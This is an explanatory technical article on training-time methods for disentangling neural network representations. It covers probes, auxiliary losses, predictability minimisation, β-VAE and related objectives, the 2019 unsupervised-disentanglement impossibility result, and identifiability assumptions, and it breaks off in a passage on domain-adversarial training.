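# Training-time methods for disentangling representations in neural networks

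## What entangled features are and how training can separate them

A neural network often stores several unrelated properties of its input in the same internal units, which makes it hard to read or change one property separately from the others. Most interpretability methods deal with this problem after training, but training-time methods change the training itself so that the network learns to store the properties in separate places.

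### Layers, loss and features

A network consists of layers of units, or neurons. Each neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and usually passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The output is the neuron's activation. A layer of 1,000 neurons therefore turns every input into a list of 1,000 activations. That list is the layer's representation of the input, and one can picture it as a point in 1,000-dimensional space.

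Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss, a number that grows as the network's outputs depart from the right ones. A language model predicts the next word or piece of a word in a text, and its loss is high when it gave a low probability to the one that actually came next. The gradient of the loss gives how fast the loss would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly. Gradient descent moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. The usual loss depends only on the outputs, so the middle layers can take any form that produces good outputs.

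A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as whether a sentence has a positive tone or is in the past tense. Networks often represent a feature as a direction in the space of activations, so that a point further along the direction has more of the property. Features are entangled when one cannot read or change them separately in the units or directions under study, and disentangled when each has its own unit, direction or component.

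### Two features in two neurons

Suppose that a layer has only two neurons and represents two features of a sentence. Let s₁ be 1 for a positive tone and 0 otherwise, and let s₂ be 1 for the past tense and 0 otherwise. The neurons hold

h₁ = s₁ + s₂

h₂ = s₁ − s₂

Neither neuron represents tone or tense on its own, but the layer preserves both features. Half the sum of the two activations is s₁, and half their difference is s₂. In practice, a researcher would find such formulas by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from a network's activations. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the activations, and here two linear probes recover both features exactly on every input.

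Now take a positive sentence in the present tense, s = (1, 0), for which both neurons hold 1. Ablation means removing or zeroing a component to see what depends on it. If a researcher zeroes h₁, the probes return 0.5 for tone and −0.5 for tense. This single edit changes both features to values that no sentence has.

| Edit to h = (1, 1) | h afterwards | Tone (s₁) | Tense (s₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
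| Zero h₁ | (0, 1) | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Zero h₂ | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Remove everything along the direction (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The edit in the last row acts on a direction instead of a neuron. The activations equal s₁ times (1, 1) plus s₂ times (1, −1), and those two directions are at right angles, so removing one does not change the other. The two features are therefore entangled in the neurons but disentangled in the directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the general case: a 45° rotation away from the neuron axes makes both neurons respond to both features, although the feature directions stay at right angles and no information is lost. Rotating back undoes this mixing, but no rotation undoes superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions and some directions have to overlap.

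Showing that a property is decodable therefore does not show that it can be changed separately, or that the network uses it at all. If the next layer gave tense a weight of zero, the tense probe would still score perfectly. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe this as the difference between an association and the effect of an intervention. In their example, activations at some layer predict whether a model will refuse a harmful request. Refusal is then decodable at that layer, but the layer does not necessarily compute it, because an earlier layer might encode something else that affects both the activations and the refusal. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) distinguishes weak from strong decodability. Decodability is weak if the probe works on new data of the same kind as its training data, and strong if the same probe, without retraining,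 also works on inputs that someone has deliberately altered. Even strong decodability does not show that steering, which means changing activations along a chosen direction, would alter behaviour as a real change of input does.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the gap in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They told the model to answer factual statements falsely and took a probe that separates true statements from false ones. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites activations as a few active entries from a large dictionary of features, and ranked the features in two ways: by their alignment with the probe and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features. Ablating features that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's answer on 13 to 27 per cent of statements,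 depending on the number of features. Ablating features that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6 per cent, and ablating random ones flipped 1 per cent. When the team ranked features on half the statements and ablated them on the other half, the difference shrank to roughly 12 against 8.5 per cent, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

### Separate features and separate roles

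Disentangling a network can have either of two goals. One is to separate the features within a representation, so that tone and tense have their own neurons or directions. The other is to give the network's components separate causal roles, so that a neuron, module or attention head (a unit that moves information between positions in a text) does one job and removing it affects only that job.

Separating the features in a layer does not guarantee that later computations will use them separately. Suppose h₁ encodes only tone and h₂ encodes only tense. If later layers use h₁ to choose both adjectives and the topic of the next sentence, an edit to h₁ changes both. Conversely, a module may handle everything to do with one language and still mix hundreds of features internally.

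In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) found the first kind of mismatch in two trained language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They steered sparse-autoencoder features for sentiment, tense, voice and subject matter, and used probes on the final layer to see which concepts changed. Steering two features together had almost exactly the summed effect of steering each alone, so the features did not interfere with one another, but each still changed several concepts. On average, the effect on the intended concept was only 0.25 to 0.84 times the combined effect on unrelated ones, depending on the model and the autoencoder. The models were frozen, so these results don't test training-time methods, but they do mean that a method that only pushes directions apart may not let its user change one concept without changing others.

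Designs for interpretable language models can be grouped in a similar way. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, a survey by Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), sorts them by five principles. Two concern representations, and these are matching internal variables to human concepts and dividing the space of activations into independent parts. A third is dividing the computation into explicit modules, with a router that selects which modules process each input. The remaining two, sparsity and mathematically transparent operations, can apply to either representations or computation.

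### Places to intervene in training

We have no reason to expect ordinary training to produce the tidy layer. Suppose the next layer has to output a·s₁ + b·s₂. It can compute this from the tidy neurons with weights a and b, or from the mixed neurons with weights (a + b)/2 and (a − b)/2. Both give the same output and therefore the same loss, so the random starting weights may settle which arrangement gradient descent reaches. In a real network, the nonlinear functions make the losses differ, but the arrangement with the lower loss is not necessarily the one a person could read.

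The most direct remedy is to change the loss. An auxiliary loss is a term added to the main objective to shape something other than task performance:

L = L_task + λ · L_aux

Here λ sets the weight of the extra term. For the two neurons, L_aux could be (h₁ − s₁)² + (h₂ − s₂)². The tidy arrangement scores 0 on every sentence, and the mixed one scores 1 on a positive sentence in the present tense. Since the task loss is the same for both, any positive λ gives the tidy layer a lower total loss. When mixing does help the task, a λ that is too small does little to separate the features, and one that is too large hurts task performance. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, write the general problem in this form, as average loss plus a constant times an interpretability penalty, and also allow hard constraints.

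That penalty requires labels for the tone and tense of each sentence. Labels are therefore a second thing researchers can change, by annotating examples with concepts or by pairing examples that differ in a single property. Other penalties need no labels. A common one sums the absolute values of the activations, which pushes most of them towards zero.

A researcher can also alter the forward pass, the computation that runs from input to output. During training, one might copy h₁ from one sentence into the run on another, and train the network to produce the output that would be right if the second sentence had the first one's tone but were otherwise the same. This rewards the network for using h₁ to carry tone into the output. A researcher can also change the architecture to fix in advance which connections exist, for instance by making every prediction pass through a small layer of named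 concepts. Finally, a researcher can leave the loss and the forward pass alone and edit the gradient, so that sentences chosen for their tone update only the weights that feed h₁.

These options can be combined. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) keeps the standard sequence of data curation, architecture and loss design, optimisation and evaluation, and adds interpretability constraints at every stage. The options also have different weaknesses, as the essay *A Taxonomy of Training-Time Interpretability* shows by comparing architectural constraints with added loss terms. Gradient descent cannot violate an architectural constraint, but how much the constraint reduces the model's ability may become clear only after training. A loss term is easy to tune or to confine to certain layers, but the task loss can overwhelm it.

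### Why act during training, and what it risks

A post-hoc method is an interpretability method applied to a network after training. Such methods have a large practical advantage because they work on existing models and don't reduce their performance. However, they usually study an approximation of the network rather than the network itself. In the Gemma experiment, the sparse autoencoder reconstructed the activations with a normalised squared error of 0.21, and the analysis misses whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

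A stand-in can also mislead. Rudin and colleagues cite COMPAS, a proprietary formula that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica built an approximation of it in which race was an important variable, and inferred that COMPAS itself depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin and colleagues consider that inference faulty. Gao and colleagues therefore reserve the word "intrinsic" for designs that compute their output using the interpretable parts, so that changing a part changes the output.

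Timing may be another reason to intervene early in training. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, followed 12 linguistic concepts through 19 training checkpoints of two Pythia models, with 410 million and one billion parameters. At each checkpoint they measured how strongly the gradient of the loss concentrated on the directions that a probe uses for a concept, compared with a control probe trained on random labels. This measure first peaked before the steepest rise in decodability for 11 of the 12 concepts in the smaller model and 9 in the larger. For grammatical and semantic categories in the larger model, most peaks fell between steps 64 and 1,000 of a run of 143,000 steps. A researcher who waits until a probe can easily find a concept has therefore usually missed the first peak. But the study only observed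 training, and the gradient concentrated again on some concepts much later, so the effect of an early intervention might not last.

Researchers disagree about the drawbacks of separating features during training. Rudin and colleagues see no evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, and argue that interpretable models often become more accurate because people can find their faults. Their evidence comes mainly from tabular data and image classifiers. For language models, Gao and colleagues list losses in expressive power, slower training and unstable optimisation, and most of the designs they survey have been tested only at small or moderate scale. Developers also have to decide before training which features to separate, and Rudin and colleagues warn that finding the right definition of interpretability may take several rounds. A poor training objective may mean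 retraining the model, which takes more work than discarding a poor post-hoc tool.

A layer may also satisfy the objective without becoming easier to understand. *A Taxonomy of Training-Time Interpretability* points out that a neuron that fires for a single arbitrary word fragment satisfies a sparsity penalty but explains nothing. The post *goodfire and training on interpretability* restates a related objection, that optimising against any interpretability tool eventually degrades the tool, because training removes what a detector can find and leaves the same behaviour in a form it can't. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* accepts that every added loss term creates pressure for gradient descent to break it. It argues that an intervention must be very robust if breaking it is the only way to do well on the task, but that if another good solution exists, the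 intervention need only be harder to break than that solution is to reach. *Intentional design*, an essay from Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, similarly adopts the principle of not pushing against what gradient descent is teaching the model. The two-neuron layer is the easy case because its tidy and mixed forms do the task equally well. When a layer has more features to store than neurons, sharing neurons between features can lower the task loss, and a penalty on sharing then works directly against the task objective.

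## Statistical independence as a training goal, and the 2019 proof of its limits

The penalty that produced the tidy two-neuron layer required labels for the tone and tense of every sentence. The classic alternative, training units to be statistically independent, needs no labels. Two variables are independent if knowing one gives no information about the other. If the properties behind the data vary independently, a network with one unit per property has independent units. Many researchers hoped the converse would hold, so that training units to be independent would make each unit represent one property. A theorem published in 2019 rules this out unless the learner has further information or makes further assumptions.

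### Redundancy reduction and predictability minimisation

The idea came from the study of the senses. In the 1950s the psychologist Fred Attneave and the physiologist Horace Barlow each proposed that the brain recodes sensory messages to exploit their redundancy, the regularities that make parts of a message predictable. Barlow explains in *Redundancy reduction revisited* (2001) that such a code need not lose information, because one can reconstruct the input from it.

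Barlow (1989), in *Unsupervised Learning*, argued that independent elements let a learner form associations with logical functions of the elements, such as "red and moving", as well as with single elements. Barlow, Kaushal and Mitchison (1989), in *Finding Minimum Entropy Codes*, looked for such elements by searching for reversible codes whose individual bits have the smallest total entropy. Entropy measures how unpredictable a variable is on average. The bits' total entropy can't fall below the entropy of the whole code, and equals it only when the bits are independent.

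Barlow later gave up part of the idea. He had expected the brain to save neurons by compressing its input, but the two human optic nerves contain about two million fibres and the first visual area of the cortex has about a billion neurons. A compressed code also makes it hard to count how often a particular input occurs, since no element is active for that input alone. Barlow reports that, in a simple model, reliably counting R different inputs takes about R elements, although log₂ R are enough to represent them. For 1,024 inputs, that is about 1,024 elements instead of 10. He still held that a good code makes hidden regularities explicit, and concluded that the best code depends on its use, which means that a code can have independent elements and still be awkward to read.

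Schmidhuber (1992), in *Learning Factorial Codes by Predictability Minimization*, turned independence into a training objective for neural networks. Each unit outputs a number between 0 and 1. For each unit there is also a predictor, a separate network that receives the outputs of all the other units and tries to predict this one. Let yᵢᵖ be the output of unit i on input p, and Pᵢᵖ the prediction of it. The total error is

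V = ½ Σᵢ Σₚ (Pᵢᵖ − yᵢᵖ)²

Training adjusts the predictors to lower V and the units to raise it. Suppose two units both encode the same property, which is present in half the inputs. Each predictor can copy the other unit's output, so V is zero. If the units instead encode two independent properties, each present half the time, the best prediction is always 0.5 and the squared error is 0.25 for each unit. Raising V therefore pushes the units to encode different properties.

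The predictors need their own hidden layers. If a third unit is on only when exactly one of the first two is on, and always on in that case, no linear predictor can detect the relationship, but a nonlinear one can predict the third unit perfectly. The units also need an error signal from good predictors, so Schmidhuber's offline version trained the predictors for five passes through the data before each update of the units. An online version updated both together, with a learning rate ten times higher for the predictors.

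Schmidhuber began with a longer objective that also rewarded binary outputs and accurate reconstruction of the input, but its terms could conflict and required tuning. He conjectured that V alone is highest for a code of independent binary units whenever such a code exists, but could justify this only in special cases. His experiments were small illustrations, and he warned that gradient methods might get stuck at local maxima.

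### Variational autoencoders and the three parts of their penalty

Most later work on independence starts from the variational autoencoder, or VAE. An autoencoder has an encoder, which turns an input x into a short list of numbers z, and a decoder, which reconstructs x from z. The entries of z are called latents. In a VAE the encoder outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for each latent, and the decoder receives a random sample from the resulting Gaussian distribution, written q(z|x). Training maximises the average over all inputs of

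E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term is high when the decoder gives the original input a high probability. The second is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another and is zero only when they are the same. The reference distribution p(z), called the prior, is usually a Gaussian with independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1.

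For a single latent, the divergence is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). A latent that ignores the input can keep μ = 0 and σ² = 1, which makes the divergence zero. A latent with mean 1 and variance 0.25 has a divergence of 0.82 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The KL term therefore penalizes the information that the latents carry about each input.

Higgins and colleagues introduced β-VAE in 2017 by multiplying this charge by a constant β, usually greater than 1:

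E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

On simple images, well-chosen values of β gave latents that each controlled something recognisable, such as position or size. However, reconstructions got worse, which *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) attributes to the information lost in the restricted latents. The formula also left unclear why a larger penalty should separate such factors.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, answered by splitting the charge. Let q(z) be the distribution of latents over the whole data set, which one samples by picking an input at random and then sampling from its q(z|x). Averaged over the data, the KL term is exactly

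I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ ∏ⱼ q(zⱼ)) + Σⱼ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ))

The mutual information I(x; z) measures how much information the latents carry about which input produced them. The middle term, total correlation, compares the latents' joint distribution with the one they would have if they were independent but kept their individual distributions, and it is zero exactly when the latents are independent. The last sum, the per-dimension KL, measures how far each latent's distribution is from the prior.

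For two jointly Gaussian latents with correlation ρ, total correlation is −½ ln(1 − ρ²). It is about 0.09 nats at ρ = 0.4 and 0.51 nats at ρ = 0.8, and it grows without limit as ρ approaches 1.

β-VAE raises the charge on all three parts, including the mutual information that the decoder needs. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, argued that the extra charge on information was unnecessary and perhaps harmful. Their method, FactorVAE, leaves the VAE objective as it is and subtracts an extra γ times the total correlation. Chen and colleagues' method, β-TCVAE, gives each of the three parts its own weight and raises only the weight on total correlation. The two objectives are equivalent when β = 1 + γ, as the weights show.

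| Method | Mutual information | Total correlation | Per-dimension KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| β-VAE | β | β | β |
| FactorVAE | 1 | 1 + γ | 1 |
| β-TCVAE | 1 | β | 1 |

The methods differ in how they estimate total correlation, which is hard to compute because q(z) depends on every input in the data set. FactorVAE uses a discriminator, an extra network trained to tell real latent vectors from shuffled ones. Shuffling permutes each latent's values separately across a batch, which preserves each latent's distribution but breaks the dependence between latents. If D(z) is the discriminator's probability that a vector is real, the average of log[D(z)/(1 − D(z))] over real vectors estimates the total correlation. The encoder trains to lower this estimate while the discriminator trains to classify better, much as Schmidhuber's units and predictors train against one another.

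β-TCVAE needs no second network. It estimates q(z) from the current batch, with weights that correct for a sampling problem: a latent vector is very likely under the input that produced it and very unlikely under most others, so a naive average over a few random inputs comes out too low. The corrected estimate is still biased, but it adds no settings to tune.

DIP-VAE penalises covariances between latents. AnnealedVAE penalises the distance between the KL term and a target C, which rises from zero during training so that the network can add factors gradually. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) combines a weight β, a total-correlation weight γ and a target C in one loss. This loss reduces to β-VAE when γ and C are zero, and to FactorVAE when β = 1 and C = 0.

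On images of simple shapes and synthetic faces, Chen and colleagues found that β-TCVAE separated the known factors better than β-VAE for a given quality of the generative model. Removing the penalty on mutual information made no significant difference, which supports their view that the penalty on total correlation accounts for the improvement. They also reported that models with lower total correlation tended to be better disentangled. But low total correlation is not sufficient. Kim and Mnih point out that if q(z|x) equals the prior for every input, total correlation is zero and the latents carry no information about the input.

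### Why independent latents can still be entangled

In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018, published at a 2019 conference), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues asked whether any method of this kind is guaranteed to find the true factors. This is a question of identifiability, meaning whether the training objective and data determine those factors up to harmless changes such as reordering.

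Suppose that images show a shape whose horizontal position s₁ and size s₂ are independent, each with a Gaussian distribution of mean 0 and variance 1. A generator g turns the two factors into an image, x = g(s₁, s₂). Now rotate the factors by 45 degrees:

t₁ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2

t₂ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2

Each new variable has variance ½(1 + 1) = 1, and their covariance is ½(1 − 1) = 0. They are jointly Gaussian, so zero covariance makes them independent. The pair (t₁, t₂) therefore has the same distribution as (s₁, s₂), and its total correlation is also zero. But moving the shape one unit to the right changes both t₁ and t₂ by about 0.71, so each mixes position with size.

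A learner that sees only images can't determine whether the true factors are position and size or the two mixtures, t₁ and t₂. A second generator could take t₁ and t₂ as inputs, undo the rotation and then apply g, producing the same images with the same probabilities. In the two-neuron layer, probes trained on labels could find the directions for tone and tense, but without labels, nothing in a round Gaussian cloud distinguishes one pair of perpendicular directions from another.

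This argument is especially easy to make for Gaussian factors. If position and size were uniformly distributed, their values would fill a square, and a 45-degree rotation would turn it into a diamond. The rotated variables would then be dependent, since t₁ can reach its extreme value only when t₂ is near zero. Linear independent component analysis (ICA) uses such non-Gaussian structure to recover independent sources from a linear mixture. This does not work with a nonlinear generator, because a nonlinear change of variables can bend the diamond back into a square.

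The general proof does this explicitly for any independent factors that have a density:

1. Replace each factor by its rank, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the share of the distribution below it. The ranks are independent and uniform.
2. Stretch each rank into a standard Gaussian variable.
3. Multiply the resulting vector by an orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) that has no zero entries.
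4. Reverse the stretching, and then turn the ranks back into values with the original distributions.

All the steps except the matrix multiplication act on one coordinate at a time. The output has the same distribution as the original factors, but changing any one factor changes every output almost everywhere. Formally, for d > 1 factors with density p(s) = ∏ᵢ p(sᵢ), there are infinitely many invertible functions f for which f(s) has the same distribution as s and ∂fᵢ/∂sⱼ ≠ 0 almost everywhere for all i and j. Each such f gives an alternative generator that fits the data perfectly but has completely entangled factors.

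Hyvärinen and Pajunen had already shown in 1999 that nonlinear ICA has no unique solution in general, and Locatello and colleagues say their main addition is the explicit construction of completely entangled alternatives. They note that the theorem applies to learners that are given only x and place no restriction on the generator. A practical method has inductive biases, or built-in preferences for some solutions over others, that come from its architecture, noise and optimiser. These biases could favour the true factors on real data, but that has to be tested experimentally.

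### What 12,000 models showed

The same team tested six methods, including β-VAE, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, on seven image data sets with known factors. On each data set, they ran every method at six penalty strengths, with 50 random seeds at each strength, for a total of 12,600 runs. A seed is a number that fixes the starting weights and other random choices. Every model had ten latents and the same architecture, so differences between runs on the same data set came from the objective, its strength or the seed.

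Stronger penalties generally lowered the total correlation of the sampled latents, as intended. After training, however, researchers usually discard the sampling noise and use the encoder's means as the representation. The total correlation of those means generally rose with the penalty, except in a version of DIP-VAE that penalises the covariance of the means themselves.

Sampling noise can keep the total correlation penalty low even when the latents' means, which carry the information, are strongly dependent. For example, if two latents have means with variance 0.1 and correlation 0.8, and sampling adds independent noise of variance 0.9 to each, the samples have variance 1 and correlation 0.08. The total correlation is then about 0.003 nats for the samples and 0.51 nats for the means.

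The choice of method also mattered less than the methods' inventors had suggested. On average, the objective alone explained 37 per cent of the variance in disentanglement scores. The objective and penalty strength together explained 59 per cent, and the random seed accounted for the rest. In many cases, a run with a poor penalty strength scored higher than a run with a good one because it had a luckier seed. No method was consistently best across data sets and scores.

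A user without labels can't reduce the problem of such variation by training fifty models and keeping the best, because computing the disentanglement scores requires the true factors. Locatello and colleagues therefore tested whether quantities available without labels, such as reconstruction error, the KL term and total correlation, could substitute for the scores. Some correlated with the scores on some data sets, but no pattern was reliable enough to select a model.

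They also tried to transfer good settings from labelled data sets. They picked the setting that scored highest on a given metric for one seed, then compared a model trained with that setting against a randomly selected model. With the same data set and metric but a new seed, the transferred setting did at least as well in 80.7 per cent of trials. This fell to 59.3 per cent on a different data set, and to 54.9 per cent, little better than chance, when both the data set and the metric changed. Even with the right setting, a user could not tell a good seed from a bad one.

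The team found no reliable link between higher disentanglement scores and learning later tasks from fewer examples. They measured this efficiency as accuracy with 100 examples divided by accuracy with 10,000. They interpret the result cautiously because the models seldom separated the factors well, and the images were simple. The team had also fixed the penalty strengths in advance, so a specialist tuning one method might do better, but that tuning would require labels or some other guide to the true factors.

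### Extra data that expose a rotation

The theorem applies when any generator is allowed and the data consist only of x. Researchers can therefore restore identifiability by collecting data that the entangled model doesn't fit or by adopting an assumption that it violates. Either approach can rule out the rotated Gaussian if it treats position and size differently, because the rotation goes undetected only while the two are interchangeable.

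One such source of asymmetry is an auxiliary variable, an extra observation attached to each data point, such as the time or place of recording. Time-contrastive learning, which Hyvärinen and Morioka introduced in 2016, uses time segments. The identifiable VAE (iVAE) extends the idea to other observed variables. Both methods assume that the factors are independent within each segment or group but their distributions change between groups.

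Suppose position and size both have variance 1 in the first segment, but position has variance 4 in the second. In the first segment the rotated pair is independent, as before. In the second, t₁ and t₂ each have variance 2.5 and their covariance is ½(4 − 1) = 1.5, so their correlation is 0.6 and their total correlation is 0.22 nats. A model required to make the latents independent in every segment can use (s₁, s₂) but not (t₁, t₂).

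Two segments are enough to expose this particular rotation, but a nonlinear generator allows many other alternative solutions. Wu (2026) notes in *Beyond ICA* that for d Gaussian factors, the theorems behind time-contrastive learning and iVAE need more than 2d groups whose distributions differ sufficiently, so ten factors would need at least 21 groups. The groups don't have to be based on labels for the factors. For example, a time stamp separates position from size only because their variances change differently over time.

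Paired examples can help distinguish the true factors from rotated versions of them. If two images show the same shape at the same size but one unit apart, the true factors differ by (1, 0), while the rotated variables differ by about (0.71, 0.71). A training method that favors explanations in which few latents change will select the true factors. The pairs must be varied, because if position and size always changed together by the same amount, only one rotated variable would change, and the method would select the rotated variables instead. Locatello and colleagues listed this kind of grouping among the promising alternatives to purely unsupervised training.

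Interventional data come from experiments that change how some of the factors arise. Such data matter most when the factors influence one another, because independence is then the wrong target even for a perfect learner. Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Block Disentanglement in CRL*, study causal representation learning (CRL), which aims to recover the factors and the causal links between them. They compare the gradients of the data's log-density before and after an intervention. When the gradients are expressed in terms of the true factors, they can differ only for the factors that the intervention targets and those factors' direct causes. This pattern helps locate the factors in the image.

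Recovering every factor separately in this way takes strong assumptions. In the general nonlinear case, each intervention has to act on one factor and remove the influence of its causes, and the interventions have to come in matched pairs with sufficiently different effects. The samples also have to be independent, and the number of factors has to be known. Acartürk and colleagues drop the assumptions about individual interventions. They require instead that the affected factors include all their own direct causes, and that the interventions together change the distribution in enough directions. Under these weaker assumptions, they recover the affected factors only as a block. Factors outside the block are not mixed into it, but those within it may remain mixed with one another.

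The resulting method retained significant information about the affected block even when further assumptions failed, in a simulated task of estimating a robot's pose from images. A block may be enough to keep the robot's joints separate from the background, but not to adjust one joint alone.

### Restrictions on the generator

Assumptions about the generator can replace extra data. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, assume that different factors change the observation in perpendicular directions. For example, if c₁ is the change in an image per unit of position, and c₂ the change per unit of size, then c₁ · c₂ = 0 at every point. They call this functional orthogonality, a condition on how the factors change the image rather than on how often their values occur together.

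For the rotated generator, the corresponding directions are (c₁ − c₂)/√2 and (c₁ + c₂)/√2, and their inner product is ½(|c₁|² − |c₂|²). If position changes the image by 3 units and size by 1, the inner product is ½(9 − 1) = 4, so the assumption rules out the rotated generator. If position and size change the image equally, the inner product is zero and the rotated generator also satisfies the assumption. The distribution of the factors must then distinguish the two generators, as in linear ICA, which is why the result for independent factors allows at most one Gaussian factor.

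Orthogonality alone can't identify dependent factors. For example, the position of a ball on a rectangular field can be described by Cartesian coordinates (across and along) or polar coordinates (distance and angle from the centre), and in both systems the two coordinates correspond to perpendicular movements. But every position across the field can occur with every position along it, while the greatest possible distance from the centre depends on the angle. Simon and colleagues therefore assume that all combinations of factor values are possible, even if some are rare. They prove that this assumption, together with orthogonality and some technical conditions, including one on how factors interact, makes dependent factors identifiable up to reordering and a separate rescaling of each.

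A test of the theory used 720 normalising flows, which are invertible networks that map data to a simple distribution. All the flows fitted the data about equally well. Those trained without the orthogonality penalty failed to recover the factors, and adding the penalty often brought recovery close to perfect, whether or not the factors were independent. The generators in these experiments satisfied the theory's assumptions by design, so the results confirm that the penalty works when the theory applies. They don't show how often the factors behind natural images satisfy those assumptions.

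The work also offers an explanation of why VAEs sometimes succeed. The training loss of an ordinary normalising flow contains the same total-correlation penalty as a VAE's, yet flows don't usually separate factors. VAEs also restrict the encoder's Gaussian q(z|x) to have no covariance between latents. Suppose that, given an image, position has variance 0.01 and size has variance 0.25. After a 45-degree rotation of the latents, the two uncertainties have a covariance of −0.12, which such an encoder can't represent. Its closest approximation lowers the VAE objective by 0.96 nats for that image, so the objective favours the unrotated solution even though the rotated decoder fits the data just as well.

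To test this explanation, Simon and colleagues replaced the encoder's restricted Gaussian in β-VAE with a flexible distribution that allows covariances. Averaged over ten seeds, a standard disentanglement score fell from 0.53 to 0.18 on images of coloured 3D shapes, and from 0.19 to 0.10 on simpler 2D shapes. The drop supports the explanation, because the score should have risen or stayed the same if independence were enough. However, the β-VAE scores on the 3D shapes had a standard deviation of 0.30, so the restriction does not reliably produce disentanglement in any single run.

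Simon and colleagues present their theorems as a challenge to the claim that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible, but the two results are compatible. Orthogonality is the sort of inductive bias that Locatello and colleagues said a method would need. Requiring it removes the entangled rival from the class of permitted generators, but there is no way to tell from the images alone whether it removed the right one. If the true factors were the rotated pair, the data would be identical and the method would still return position and size.

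Wu instead allows the unlabelled data to come from several hidden groups. The proof assumes that the factors follow a mixture of Gaussian distributions, one for each group, and that the generator consists of pieces that are each linear apart from a constant shift, as in networks with the common ReLU activation. It works by breaking symmetries, which are changes of coordinates that leave the distribution of the factors unchanged. For example, four equal round clusters at the corners of a square have such a symmetry because a quarter turn maps the set onto itself, but if the clusters all have different sizes, no turn short of a full one does this.

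Wu requires that the mixture have no such symmetry, that the boundaries between the generator's pieces leave separate traces in the data, and that no two combinations of group and piece produce the same Gaussian. Two hidden groups can then be enough, whereas the older theorems needed more than 2d labelled ones. The basic result still recovers the factors only up to a shift and a single linear map, and the map may mix all the factors. Separating them requires further conditions, including that the factors be uncorrelated within each group. The theorem also assumes that the data distribution is known exactly, but a finite data set can only approximate it.

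Sparsity can remove the mixing that remains. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) starts from models that predict the representation of one observation from that of a related one, without reconstructing either observation. Earlier work had shown that, under Gaussian assumptions, such training can recover the factors up to an unknown rotation. If colour affects one set of measurements and position another, a rotated latent that mixes the two affects both sets. DSReg therefore searches for the rotation with the fewest dependencies between latents and observed variables. Zheng and colleagues prove that this recovers each factor, up to order and sign, if no two factors affect exactly the same set of observed variables and the dependencies don't cancel by coincidence.

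DSReg can also perform the separation after training, by rotating the model's latents. The footprint condition permits overlap but excludes some ordinary cases, such as when the horizontal and vertical positions of a single shape affect exactly the same pixels. Sparsity then doesn't distinguish the two positions from their mixtures.

### When the assumptions are only roughly true

Most of these theorems assume that their conditions hold exactly. *Towards Identifiable Representations Under Misspecified Structure* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when one common condition fails. Several earlier proofs divide an observation into three parts and assume that the parts are independent once the hidden factors are known. This assumption can fail for chest X-rays when the factor of interest is the state of a patient's lung cancer. How deeply the patient breathes in, which may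 depend on the disease, also affects many regions of the image, so those regions remain related even among patients in the same disease state.

Li and colleagues measure the violation as a perturbation of the mathematical operator that the earlier proofs use to recover the factors. The proofs rely on the operator's spectral values, which generalise the eigenvalues of a matrix and have to remain distinct. If the perturbation is small compared with the gaps between them, the team can still recover the factors exactly as a group, though not yet one by one. For larger perturbations the error ε of the recovered representation satisfies

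ε ≤ (κP + κ̂P̂)/c

Here P and P̂ bound the perturbations in the true and the learned model, κ and κ̂ measure how strongly each model amplifies them, and c measures how clearly different factor values lead to different observations. The bound grows in proportion to the violation of the assumption, so a small violation need not ruin the whole representation. But the bound is useful only if c is well above zero, and it applies to the factors as a group. To separate individual factors, Li and colleagues need the small-perturbation case together with independence and sparsity. They leave approximate recovery of single factors to future work.

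## Concept labels and adversarial classifiers, 2015 to 2026

Labels resolve the ambiguity behind the impossibility theorem because they distinguish a true factor from a rotated mixture. Training can use labels either to remove an attribute from a representation or to reserve a unit or direction for it. In both cases, information that the labels don't cover is hard to control.

### Training an encoder against a classifier

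*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) describes a way to train a network on one kind of data and use it on another, for instance on film reviews with sentiment labels and then on book reviews without them. An encoder passes its representation to a label predictor, which performs the task, and to a domain classifier, which predicts whether a review is about a film or a book. The encoder is trained to make the domain classifier fail. The same method can hide any labelled attribute, and the classifier that predicts the attribute is then usually called the adversary.

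Let L_y be the task loss and L_d the adversary's loss, and let θ_f, θ_y and θ_d be the weights of the encoder, the label predictor and the adversary. With learning rate μ, one update is

θ_f ← θ_f − μ(∂L_y/∂θ_f − λ ∂L_d/∂θ_f)

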